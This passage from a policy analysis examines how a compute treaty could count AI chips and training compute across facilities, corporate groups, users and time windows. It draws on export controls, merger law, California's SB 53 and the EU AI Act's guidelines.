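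But the provision counts the compute in a supplier's network, not the total a customer rents from different suppliers. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected cloud companies would have 2,100, and no supplier would appear to need a licence under this provision. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether to separate the compute that serves these customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and treaty drafters should expect compute thresholds to prompt similar advice.

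### One chain through two tests

The Affiliates Rule and the US merger test both use a 50 percent threshold but group companies differently. In this example, extended from one BIS published with the rule, Alder and Birch are unrelated companies on the Entity List.

- Alder owns 35 percent of Cedar, and Birch owns 15 percent.
- Cedar owns 50 percent of Dogwood.
- Dogwood owns 40 percent of Elm, and a contract lets it appoint three of Elm's six directors.

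No other listed company has a stake, and no other shareholder has half of anything.

| Company | Affiliates Rule, when in force | US merger test |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Restricted, because 35 + 15 = 50 | Its own ultimate parent, because no owner has 50 percent |
| Dogwood | Restricted, because a restricted company owns half | In Cedar's group |
| Elm | Not restricted at 40 percent, though a warning sign for exporters | In Cedar's group, through the board |

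Neither test multiplies the stakes. If they did, Alder and Birch would together hold only 25 percent of Dogwood, and the Affiliates Rule would not cover it.

Suppose a compute treaty has a threshold of 16 H100s. Alder and Birch have 12 each, and Cedar, Dogwood and Elm have six each. Under the merger test, Alder and Birch are exempt and Cedar's group must declare 18. A treaty that copied the Affiliates Rule would instead link Cedar and Dogwood to the owners above them. If it added their chips to each owner's total, Alder and Birch would both reach 24 and have to declare, and Elm would be exempt with six.

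The merger test is the better model for a compute treaty. Export controls start with a list of companies that the government distrusts, so it hardly matters whether one of them owns half of a customer or two own a quarter each. A compute treaty has no such list. If it combined shareholders until their stakes reached 50 percent, it could do so for almost any company, and it would group investors who have never spoken to each other. The treaty should add up only the stakes of owners who belong to one group or have agreed to act together. Foreign-investment law has wording for this in the eCFR's *Control*, whose definition covers arrangements to act in concert as well as a "dominant minority" of votes.

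### The 25 percent convention

Laws against money laundering use a lower ownership threshold, usually 25 percent, because they are meant to identify the individuals behind a company. Britain's register of people with significant control lists anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, while the US Corporate Transparency Act uses 25 percent or more. Both also cover people who exercise control in other ways. Four partners who own a quarter each would all meet the American percentage test but not the British one, and five equal partners would meet neither.

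Other American rules set the test for grouping companies according to what is at stake. For bank ownership, a Federal Reserve notice on Justia (2020) gives three alternatives: 25 percent of any class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence over management. A telecoms rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Terms and definitions* sets a lower ownership threshold of 10 percent.

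A low ownership percentage is useful for deciding which owners a company must disclose, but it works badly as a test for adding their chips together. Suppose four investors each own a quarter of a company with 15 H100s, and each has two more of their own. If a treaty attributed all the company's chips to each investor, all four would have to declare 17 chips, although none of them can direct the company alone. A more sensible rule would require the company to name its 25 percent owners whenever it registers or buys chips, and would combine totals only where there is control. Inspectors could then see whether the same investor owned a quarter of several small chip holders.

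### California's test for AI developers

Some AI law already groups companies. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". A developer falls into this category if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A parent company with high revenue therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that has no sales.

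The law's definition of an affiliate gives no percentage for control. A company with a 90 percent owner is easy to classify, but one with a 40 percent owner and a close commercial partnership could lead to a long dispute.

The wording about affiliates applies only to revenue. The compute test depends on how much computing power "the person" has used to train the model. If two subsidiaries of one parent each did half of a training run, each might argue that it had used too little to qualify. A court might well reject that argument, since they would be training a single model, but repeating the words "together with its affiliates" in the compute test would have ruled it out. A treaty with a training threshold should include those words.

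### Objections to grouping by company

Tracing ownership costs money, and BIS concedes in the Federal Register that it can take more time than checking a list of names, especially when a company is privately held. Exporters are also strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defence. BIS expected the main provisions to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, but this estimate excludes the hours exporters would spend checking customers who turned out to be unrestricted. BIS says exporters should already be doing this work to comply with the Treasury's rule.

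Grouping rules should be less burdensome under a compute treaty than under export controls, which require a seller to investigate an unfamiliar buyer's ownership. Under a declaration rule, as under merger law, the ultimate parent would report on its own subsidiaries, which it usually has to list for its accounts and taxes anyway. The hard cases would be investment funds with stakes in hundreds of companies and groups that have deliberately made their structure complicated.

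Developers can also avoid any ownership threshold by taking stakes just below it. A developer could take 49 percent of ten companies, each with 15 H100s, and sign a contract with each to use its machines. If the threshold were lowered to 40 percent, the developer could take 39 percent instead. BIS treats a significant minority stake or overlapping directors as a red flag that calls for further checks, and it can still list a company below 50 percent by name. A test of real power, such as "decisive influence", would catch the ten contracts directly, but honest companies may not know whether an ordinary partnership makes them part of another company's group.

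Nominees, who own shares on paper but follow someone else's instructions, are harder to deal with. A rule based on beneficial ownership covers them in principle, but an investigator has to find the instructions. Chips offer more evidence than shares do, because somebody paid for them and somebody runs jobs on them. If ten unrelated shopkeepers each own 15 H100s and the same engineers log in to all of them, formal ownership matters little. But getting the login records usually requires a government willing to demand them.

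Official ownership registers would give a treaty inspector only part of the information needed to group companies, because some are nearly empty and others restrict access. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, so only certain foreign companies must still report. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against giving the general public unrestricted access to ownership registers.

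Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter can't treat an unknown stake as a small one, so missing records count against the party that would benefit if the stake were small. A compute treaty could similarly require any company that can't document its owners to declare its chips, however few it has. This would be a nuisance for a start-up with untidy paperwork, but it could end the duty by documenting its owners. A shell company set up to hide its owner would have to name them or forge the documents.

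## Choosing between facility, owner and control

A treaty can count chips together by where they are, who owns them, or who decides how they are used. This choice can determine whether the chips must be declared. For example, a hypothetical company group uses ten server rooms with 14 H100s each, 140 in all, and the treaty requires a declaration for more than 16 H100-equivalents.

- Rooms 1 to 3 are on one campus, and each belongs to a different subsidiary of the same parent company.
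- Rooms 4 to 8 are in five cities and belong directly to the parent.
- Rooms 9 and 10 are in two other cities. They belong, chips included, to an unrelated landlord, which leases both to the parent.

| What the rule adds up | Largest total | Who declares | H100s left undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room | 14 | Nobody | 140 |
| Each campus | 42 | The campus operator, for rooms 1–3 | 98 |
| Each legal owner | 70 | The parent, for rooms 4–8 (70); the landlord, for rooms 9–10 (28) | 42 |
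| Each ultimate parent | 112 | The parent, for rooms 1–8 (112); the landlord, for rooms 9–10 (28) | 0 |
| Everything whose use one party controls | 140 | The parent, for all ten rooms | 0 |

The last two rows both leave no chips undeclared, but the ultimate-parent count does so only because one landlord happens to own both leased rooms. If each room had a different landlord, neither landlord would pass 16 and those 28 chips would go undeclared. Even with a single landlord, the authorities would see two unconnected holders, one with 112 chips and one with 28, although a single company directs all 140.

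The draft by Scher and colleagues ignores ownership, so its coverage depends on how the rooms are used. It would cover the 42 chips on the campus if a campus counts as one location, and all 140 chips once the ten rooms worked on the same job.

### What each count catches

Counting compute by room is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector only has to look inside each room. But it does not prevent splitting, since an owner who knows the threshold can keep each room below it.

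Counting all the chips on a campus together catches three subsidiaries that split ownership of the site, because dividing the ownership doesn't change the number of chips. The campus operator can make the report, and an inspector needs a map and a chip count. The drawback is that this method also combines the chips of unrelated owners who share a building.

The effect of a facility-based rule depends heavily on how large a campus can be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps AI data centres, treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other and share a hardware owner or a site operator, even if no network joins them. As a rule of thumb, it defines "near" as less than 10 km apart, about 25 times the quarter-mile in the US rule for oil and gas wells. An approximate limit does no harm in a research database, but a company that faces a penalty needs to know whether buildings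 9.8 km apart count as one data centre.

Counting chips by legal owner includes those at distant sites, which a count by campus misses. The company named on the invoice reports its total, and an inspector compares its purchase records with what is in the racks. But any company can stay below the threshold by splitting its chips among subsidiaries, and honest companies often set up subsidiaries for financial reasons. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that outside investors or developers often own part of a data centre through a joint venture or a special-purpose company, as with some of xAI's sites and Meta's planned Hyperion campus. Counting by owner also makes some companies declare chips unnecessarily. A leasing firm with 14 chips in each of 20 hospitals would have to declare 280, although no hospital has more than 14 and the firm can't use any of them while the leases run.

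Adding up the chips of all companies under the same ultimate parent, as determined by the control tests of merger law, prevents a company from staying below the threshold by splitting its chips among subsidiaries. The parent can report the total from the records behind its group accounts. An inspector would start with those accounts and then need the asset list of each subsidiary, some of them abroad. This rule would wrongly apply to a conglomerate whose hospital has eight H100s and whose film studio has ten, if the two never share them.

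A declaration of the chips a company owns can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the size of its AI research. Google owned chips equal to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used the equivalent of about 1.6 million, with a plausible range from 1 million to 2.5 million. Much of the rest ran Google's other products or served cloud customers.

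Only a count based on who controls the use of chips properly covers developers that rent them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million. Both own very little of this hardware, so they would have almost nothing to declare under a treaty that counted only what companies own. The chips they use would still be on the register, but under the names of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other suppliers.

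A rule based on control of use would also cover people it shouldn't. For example, a start-up that rents 24 H100s for four hours controls more than 16 chips during that time. A treaty could exempt short rentals by counting H100-hours for rented chips. The start-up has used 96 H100-hours, whereas reaching the monitored training level set by Scher and colleagues takes about 2,800 on their assumptions.

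The greater difficulty is checking who uses the compute. An inspector would need rental contracts, bills and the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Observing a data centre from outside often won't reveal its users. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not establish who uses it or how much of it they use, because the contracts are often secret. Users also change faster than buildings do. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic began renting from SpaceX in 2026, without any chips having to be moved.

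### Knowing the owner doesn't locate the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to report that about 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (78 percent) have a known corporate owner. The facilities Epoch had identified held only 15 percent.

The 20.2 million figure counts H100-equivalents sold through 2025, not individual chips, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so its numbers can differ a little from the treaty draft's 16-bit measure. The 15 percent seems to come from November 2025, when Epoch had mapped 13 large American sites. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then, so the percentage shouldn't be applied to the later total.

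Epoch has since found many more sites. It estimated that its map covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 and 46 percent on 3 December. The December estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The gap between known owners and known locations has narrowed a lot in a year, but on the central estimate Epoch still hasn't located more than half of the capacity.

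The missing part matters most for splitting. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, and warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about one kilowatt per H100, 100 megawatts could power about 100,000 H100s. The ten rooms in the invented case would each draw about 14 kilowatts.

Ownership data doesn't fill this gap because researchers compile it without tracing where the chips are installed. They start from the revenue of chip makers such as NVIDIA, then divide the chips among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates. A chip maker usually records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for somebody else. The final owner can then install the machines in any building it owns or rents, in any country.

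Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents, but the site table that Epoch published in June 2026 gives locations for only about 940,000 of them, at 11 Google sites that were running by the end of 2025. Researchers know who owns the other 4 million but could not tell an inspector where to find them.

Sales records can also list chips in the wrong country. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A register based on the original sales might still list those chips in Malaysia.

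The reverse problem, a known building with an unknown owner, is common at sites developers build for tenants. One such site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, held an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Epoch's table gives its location and size but leaves the owner and user blank, as it does for American sites that QTS, STACK and Vantage run.

An owner's declaration should list the address of every chip, so that inspectors can visit a random sample. This would be efficient for the largest owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If these five companies honestly declared their chips and addresses, their declarations would cover more compute than Epoch's map of 99 sites does.

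They wouldn't help with the H100-equivalents that have no named company. About 1.1 million of these went to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to other owners, including smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and businesses that Epoch can't identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these but would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough to fill more than 70,000 rooms with 14 H100s each.

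### Clouds, landlords and leases

A cloud company should declare the chips it owns, whoever rents them. It may not know how many chips a customer rents in total, because the customer can also rent from other suppliers. The customer must therefore be responsible for adding up the chips it rents. To check the customer's figure, an authority would need returns from every supplier, with enough proof of identity to match each customer's records across suppliers.

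Some arrangements make it hard to say who the user is. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers whether such machines count as OpenAI's compute, and estimates that the answer could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. The developer may earn money from the machines without being able to switch them to research.

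Revenue would be a poor test of control. OpenAI received 20 percent of Microsoft's revenue from this business until a renegotiation in April 2026, and now receives none. A revenue test would have moved the chips from one company's total to the other's that month, even though the chips went on doing the same work. A better test is who can reassign the chips to training a model, which for Microsoft's machines is presumably Microsoft.

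Colocation landlords supply space, electricity and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, usually in locked cages. The landlord doesn't control the chips and often doesn't know how many there are. But it meters the electricity, and a tenant that draws 14 kilowatts can't be running 100 H100s. A treaty could require landlords to report each AI tenant's name and power supply. Inspectors could then check the tenant's own declaration against the landlord's report, though only roughly, since ordinary servers use power too.

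Leasing allows the ownership of chips to change while everything else stays the same. The group in the invented case could sell its own 112 chips to eight unrelated banks, 14 to each, and lease them back the same day. The counts by legal owner and by ultimate parent would then show only the landlord's 28 chips, while the control count would still be 140. A lender that only holds chips as security neither owns nor directs them unless the borrower defaults, so it should have nothing to declare until then.

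### Universities and volunteers

Suppose four universities jointly buy 24 H100s. If all 24 are in one machine room, counting chips by campus puts the total over the threshold, and the host university declares them. If each university keeps six, no campus or owner passes the threshold, and no university controls the others. But a shared job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, may still let one researcher use all 24 at once.

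The body that runs the scheduler is the natural one to report. Even if it limits each job to six chips, an administrator can change that setting in a minute. The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach to captive chemicals depends on what a plant could isolate, not on what it normally does. Under that approach, all 24 chips would count.

Most universities have little reason to hide a cluster, but inspectors shouldn't expect to spot one in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for finding data centres in such images missed a small university cluster of about 0.5 megawatts. That much power can run about 500 H100s, some 30 times the threshold.

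Volunteer networks are harder still. Thousands of people might each lend a home computer to one training run over the internet. The computers share no facility, owner or parent company. A coordinator hands out the work, but any volunteer can leave at any moment, so "control" describes the arrangement poorly.

Scher and colleagues' draft covers volunteer networks because it applies to AI chips "networked to perform workloads together", whatever the distance between them. It then requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility, which is impossible for a network spread across several thousand homes. The declaration rule therefore effectively bans volunteer networks above the threshold. A treaty that only required declarations could make the coordinator register the run and report its total capacity, without the volunteers' addresses. If the software had no coordinator, whoever started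 the run would be the only plausible person to declare it.

### Counting each chip once

Several parties can have a good reason to declare the same chip. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is building the site, Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them. The campus has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. If all three companies declared the full amount and an official added up their declarations, the United States would appear to have more than 3 million there.

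Researchers avoid double counting by assigning each chip to one party. Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company in its ownership figures, and excludes chips that a developer's parent rents to others from the developer's usage figures. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic therefore don't count towards Google DeepMind's total. But they appear in both Google's ownership figure and Anthropic's usage figure, so adding those two figures would count them twice.

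A treaty needs totals for both owners and users. It can get both from a register with one entry per chip, identified by serial number, and separate fields for the site operator, the owner and the user. The authority can sort the register by any of these fields. A national total counts each chip once, even if several companies report it.

One party still has to create the entry, and the hardware owner is the best default because it has the invoice and the serial numbers and can usually find out where the chips are. Within a corporate group, the ultimate parent can file for the whole group. If no owner or group exceeds the threshold, the duty to file should fall to the user or site operator whose total exceeds it, and the owners should have to supply the serial numbers.

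In the ten-room case, the parent would create entries for the 112 chips in rooms 1 to 8, and the landlord would create entries for its own 28 chips in rooms 9 and 10. The parent would then cite the landlord's entries to complete its total of 140. The two companies' totals add up to 168 because the landlord's chips count towards both, but the register contains only 140 chips. If two landlords owned one room each, neither would have to declare, and the parent would file for both rooms.

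When chips are in one country and their owner or user is in another, the country where the chips are located should keep the register entry, because its inspectors can visit them. Portugal, for example, should keep the entry for a site at Sines where, according to Epoch, the British cloud company Nscale owns the hardware and Microsoft uses it. Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes it on to its own customers, so a site like this can have a fourth party. Scher and colleagues' draft already makes each state responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction. The treaty body could then combine the national registers to find how much compute a user has abroad.

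### Any test or every test?

A treaty that uses more than one count has to say how they combine. If the tests are cumulative, chips count together only when all of them hold. If the tests are alternatives, a holder must declare when any one total passes the threshold. The ten rooms give very different results:

- Same campus *and* same legal owner: nothing to declare, because a different subsidiary owns each room on the campus.
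- Same campus *and* same ultimate parent: 42 to declare.
- Same campus *or* same legal owner: all 140 to declare. The campus test catches rooms 1 to 3, and the owner test catches the parent's 70 and the landlord's 28.

The third result is surprisingly good for two crude tests that don't require anyone to trace a corporate group or read a lease. But the group could hide 42 chips again by moving its three subsidiaries to three separate cities. Adding the ultimate-parent test would stop that. The group would then lease from many small landlords, and only a control test would cover those chips.

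A rule that counts chips together if they share a facility, an owner or a controller is harder to evade than one that requires all three, because someone splitting up their compute must avoid every link rather than just the easiest one. But requiring more than one link makes the rule less likely to catch unrelated parties. For example, ten unrelated tenants with two H100s each on the same campus would have to declare under a campus test alone, but not if the rule also required a common owner.

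How much this matters depends on what a declaration leads to. The Clean Air Act's three conditions must all hold, which makes some sense in a law that can force a plant to install expensive equipment. If declaring chips meant only filling in a form, wrongly catching ten tenants would do little harm. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it can mean resident inspectors and advance approval before moving a chip, so treating any one link as enough puts a heavy burden on anyone caught by accident.

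A treaty could separate registration from continuous monitoring. Exceeding any of the totals would require registration, but monitoring would apply only where one party could run a single job on more than 16 of the chips. The ten tenants would only have to file a short return through their landlord, while the splitter with 140 chips would have to register and be monitored. The authority would have more work, because it would have to decide whether monitoring applied to each new entry, and some holders would lie about what their systems can do.

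A rule that groups chips if they share a building *or* an owner also needs careful wording, because these links can form chains. Suppose two unrelated firms each keep five H100s in a shared building and five more in their own offices. The building holds ten chips and each firm owns ten, so every total is well below the threshold of 16. But if the rule also groups chips that are linked only indirectly, all 20 form one cluster. Longer chains could join many more firms. Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't specify whether its links can chain in this way. A safer rule would calculate the totals for each site, owner, group and user separately, and require a declaration if any one of them exceeds the threshold.

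## Adding up purchases and training runs over time

A count of the chips in a building today needs no period. A count of purchases, rentals or training does, because a rule that covers more than 16 chips can't be applied to a company that buys two a month until it specifies how many months to add up. This period is the look-back window, and there are three main kinds:

- A calendar window adds up everything from 1 January to 31 December, then starts again from zero.
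- A rolling window looks back a fixed time, such as 12 months, from each new transaction.
- An unlimited window never drops anything.

Suppose a treaty requires a declaration from anyone who buys more than 16 H100s within the window, and three companies each buy 20 in two batches of ten. Their largest totals would be:

| Dates of the two purchases | Calendar year | Rolling 12 months | Unlimited |
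|---|---|---|---|
| March and June 2028 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| December 2028 and January 2029 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| January 2028 and March 2029 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The calendar window misses the second company, even though that company bought its chips closer together than the first did. The rolling window misses only the company that waited more than a year. Some windows are much shorter. US banks, for example, add up a customer's cash transactions over a single day.

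### A December order and a January order

The United States briefly had a rule that counted AI chip exports by calendar year. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS later declined to enforce, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with an exception for small quantities. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set the limit at 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each "ultimate consignee", or about 1,700 H100s.

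A company could therefore have received 1,700 H100s in the last week of December and another 1,700 in the first week of January. An official notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), says the permitted quantities are well below what is needed to train the most advanced models. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take about 138 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 3,400 would take about 69. A rolling 12-month window would have limited the company to 1,700 H100s until the following December.

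The exception was much stricter about who received the chips. It defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owned them, so a group couldn't claim a separate allowance for each subsidiary. It also counted shipments from all exporters together, even if they passed through different intermediaries. But an owner headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could count a shipment against the allowance of another company that would operate the chips. A Japanese cloud company supplying five operators could apparently have owned 8,500 H100s this way.

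An exporter couldn't see what other exporters had sent, so it had to get a signed statement from the consignee. The required wording was weak because the consignee certified only that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year. A company with 1,600 H100s could truthfully sign that while ordering 1,000 more. On a better form, the consignee would state the total received so far and the size of the new order.

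The text also left some doubt about which year a shipment counted toward. One paragraph limited the exports *made* in a calendar year, while the definition of the cumulative total counted chips *received* that year. Chips that left in December and arrived in January could fall in either year, as with the chemical shipments that cause mismatches in OPCW records.

The exception is no longer in force. The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists the low-processing exception among the deleted provisions. Compliance with most of the Diffusion Rule was due from 15 May 2025, but BIS gave up enforcing it that month, so there is probably little experience of how the allowance worked.

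The same rule used a longer window for countries. Lowell, Rodriguez-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion*, describe a cap of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, on the total each affected country could install from 2025 through 2027, with no reset at the start of each year.

### The EU's two-year rule for mergers

When officials calculate turnover under EU merger law, Article 5(2) of the Merger Regulation treats deals between the same two parties within two years as one, as Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria explain in *Merger Control 2025* (2025). The rule is meant to stop companies from escaping review by splitting a transaction. Because the two-year period can start on any date, the rule also applies to deals split between December and January.

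Officials don't have to prove that the companies meant to split anything, or even that the deals were connected. A different EU test, which treats linked deals as one transaction, is much harder to meet. The law firm Willkie reports that the deals must depend on each other, so that none would go ahead without the rest, and that even this isn't enough. Two chip orders would usually fail that test because either makes sense without the other, but a two-year rule would combine them based on their dates alone.

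Like the US merger rule that adds up purchases from one seller, the two-year rule would miss a buyer who used several dealers. The US exception for chips avoided this problem but used the wrong time period. A treaty could fix both problems by adding up everything one corporate group receives from all suppliers in any 24 months.

A buyer may also plan a series of purchases in advance. Under EU merger law, companies need clearance for a multi-step transaction before they carry out the first step. Similarly, a developer that signs a contract for 15 H100s now and 15 next year should declare all 30 when it signs.

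### Counting training by model

The EU's AI Act counts training compute for each model rather than over a fixed period. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

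Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Any later work the developer does on it, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, so pausing for a year between two stages of training doesn't reset the compute count.

The rules on preparatory work are less simple:

| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Generating training data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
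| Generating training data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It could exclude that computation from the total by publishing the data.

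The distillation exemption leaves a larger gap. A developer could train a parent model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then use another 9 × 10^24 to train a second model that learns from it. The two runs would use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but neither would pass the threshold. A treaty meant to limit what developers can build should probably add at least part of the parent's training compute to the second model's total.

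The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25. A treaty that allows the same margin could require a declaration for estimates from about 7.7 × 10^24, the lowest level at which actual use might exceed the threshold.

Developers must estimate the model's training compute before the large training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below that threshold, they must keep tracking the total. Early notice matters even more under a treaty, because inspectors can't monitor a run that has already finished.

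### One run in four stages

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor training above 10^22 FLOP. A developer could train one model in four jobs of 4 × 10^21 FLOP each, saving the weights at the end of each job and starting the next job from them.

| Stage | Count per job (FLOP) | Count per model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22, over the threshold |
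| 4 | 4 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

If compute is counted per job, the developer could take the model past 10^24, the level the draft bans, by running 112 jobs of 9 × 10^21, none of them large enough to need monitoring. Counting per model would require monitoring to start before the third job.

To count per model, each job has to begin with the total of the weights it loads. The Commission's guidelines do this when a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, so a developer can't escape by training the halves side by side. The rule does depend on knowing where the weights came from, and a dishonest developer could present the saved file as a new model. (Monitors may be able to detect consecutive jobs from other evidence.)

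The guidelines are less clear when one model branches into several. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then makes five specialised versions, using another 5 × 10^23 for each. Each version's total is 9.5 × 10^24. But if all five count as the "same model", as the guidelines' broad wording suggests, the total is 1.15 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. Elsewhere the guidelines count computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests the lower figure. A treaty should add up computation separately for each line of descent, since training a version for legal work doesn't make the medical version any more capable.

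### When somebody else modifies the model

The EU count changes when a different company continues the training. The guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, only if it makes a significant change. Their indicator for this is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. (The 10^23 is the level above which a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described it as current in July.)

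This test makes splitting easy. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of the original amount. The final model has been trained with 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but apparently neither company would have to notify the Commission. If the second company was working on behalf of the first, all the training would count as the first company's. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

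The second company might then add another 2.9 × 10^24. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up towards the one-third mark, and advises companies to track them in case they do. If each round counts separately and the latest version becomes the new "original", the permitted addition grows every time. Ten rounds at the limit would multiply the total training compute by almost 18.

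The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model, and it says few modifications currently reach a third. This threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write the documentation for a commercial product, but it would be far too lenient in a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the training compute is 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level the draft bans.

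### Chips that move before the count

Holders can also exploit the date of a count by moving hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids rotating exempt chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but an inspector would have to show why the chips moved. A treaty can remove much of the incentive by choosing a different measure of the year's holdings. Here are three invented sites, with a threshold of 16 H100s per site:

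| Site | Year-end | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 24 chips, but sends 12 away for the last two days of December | 12 | 23.9 | 24 |
| Has 60 chips in March and April and none for the rest of the year | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Has 10 chips until the end of September and 20 afterwards | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |

A year-end count misses the first two sites, and anyone can plan around it. An average catches the site that empties half its racks for two days, but not the one that holds a large cluster for two months. Under the draft's assumptions, that cluster's 60 chips could do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training in those two months, about 30 times the monitored level. A count based on peak holdings catches all three sites.

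However, a peak count also catches ordinary upgrades. A laboratory replacing 12 old H100s with 12 new ones may have 24 in the building for two weeks. The treaty could disregard the overlap if the laboratory gives notice, unplugs the old chips and documents their removal within 30 days.

Peaks can't be added up to get national totals. If 24 chips spend half the year in Leeds and half in York, each site has a peak of 24, and the sum is 48. The authority should use peaks to decide who must declare, and a count on one common date to calculate the total. Chips in transit should count as the sender's until the recipient confirms delivery. The authority could pick the date at random and announce it afterwards, so that owners can't time chip movements around the count.

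If the number of chips changes during a training run, the Commission's guidelines let the developer calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results, so there is no need to choose between a peak and an average count.

### How long a window can honest holders bear?

The treaty should count all of a holder's chip purchases, with no time limit, and subtract documented disposals. Suppose a university buys four H100s every year and scraps each after five years. It eventually has 20, but a rolling two-year count of purchases never rises above eight. An unlimited count that ignored disposals would reach 40 after ten years, even though half of those chips would be gone. The records needed are simple, because the university only has to keep an invoice and serial number for each chip it has and proof of what happened to the others. It would have to declare in the fifth year, when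 it reaches 20, because even ordinary growth would then have given it a cluster above the threshold.

A separate rolling count of purchases would still give an authority early warning of who is buying quickly. It needn't require buyers to do more than answer a letter.

Long windows are more of a burden when chips are rented. If the start-up that rents 24 H100s for four hours did so every week, it would pass the monitored training level of about 2,800 H100-hours in the thirtieth week, even if it only analysed its sales figures. A one-month window would keep the start-up far below that level, but would also let a developer rent 2,700 H100-hours every month and put about 1.15 × 10^23 FLOP into one model over a year. A 12-month window is safer, provided the start-up can meet its duty by showing that its jobs don't build on one another.

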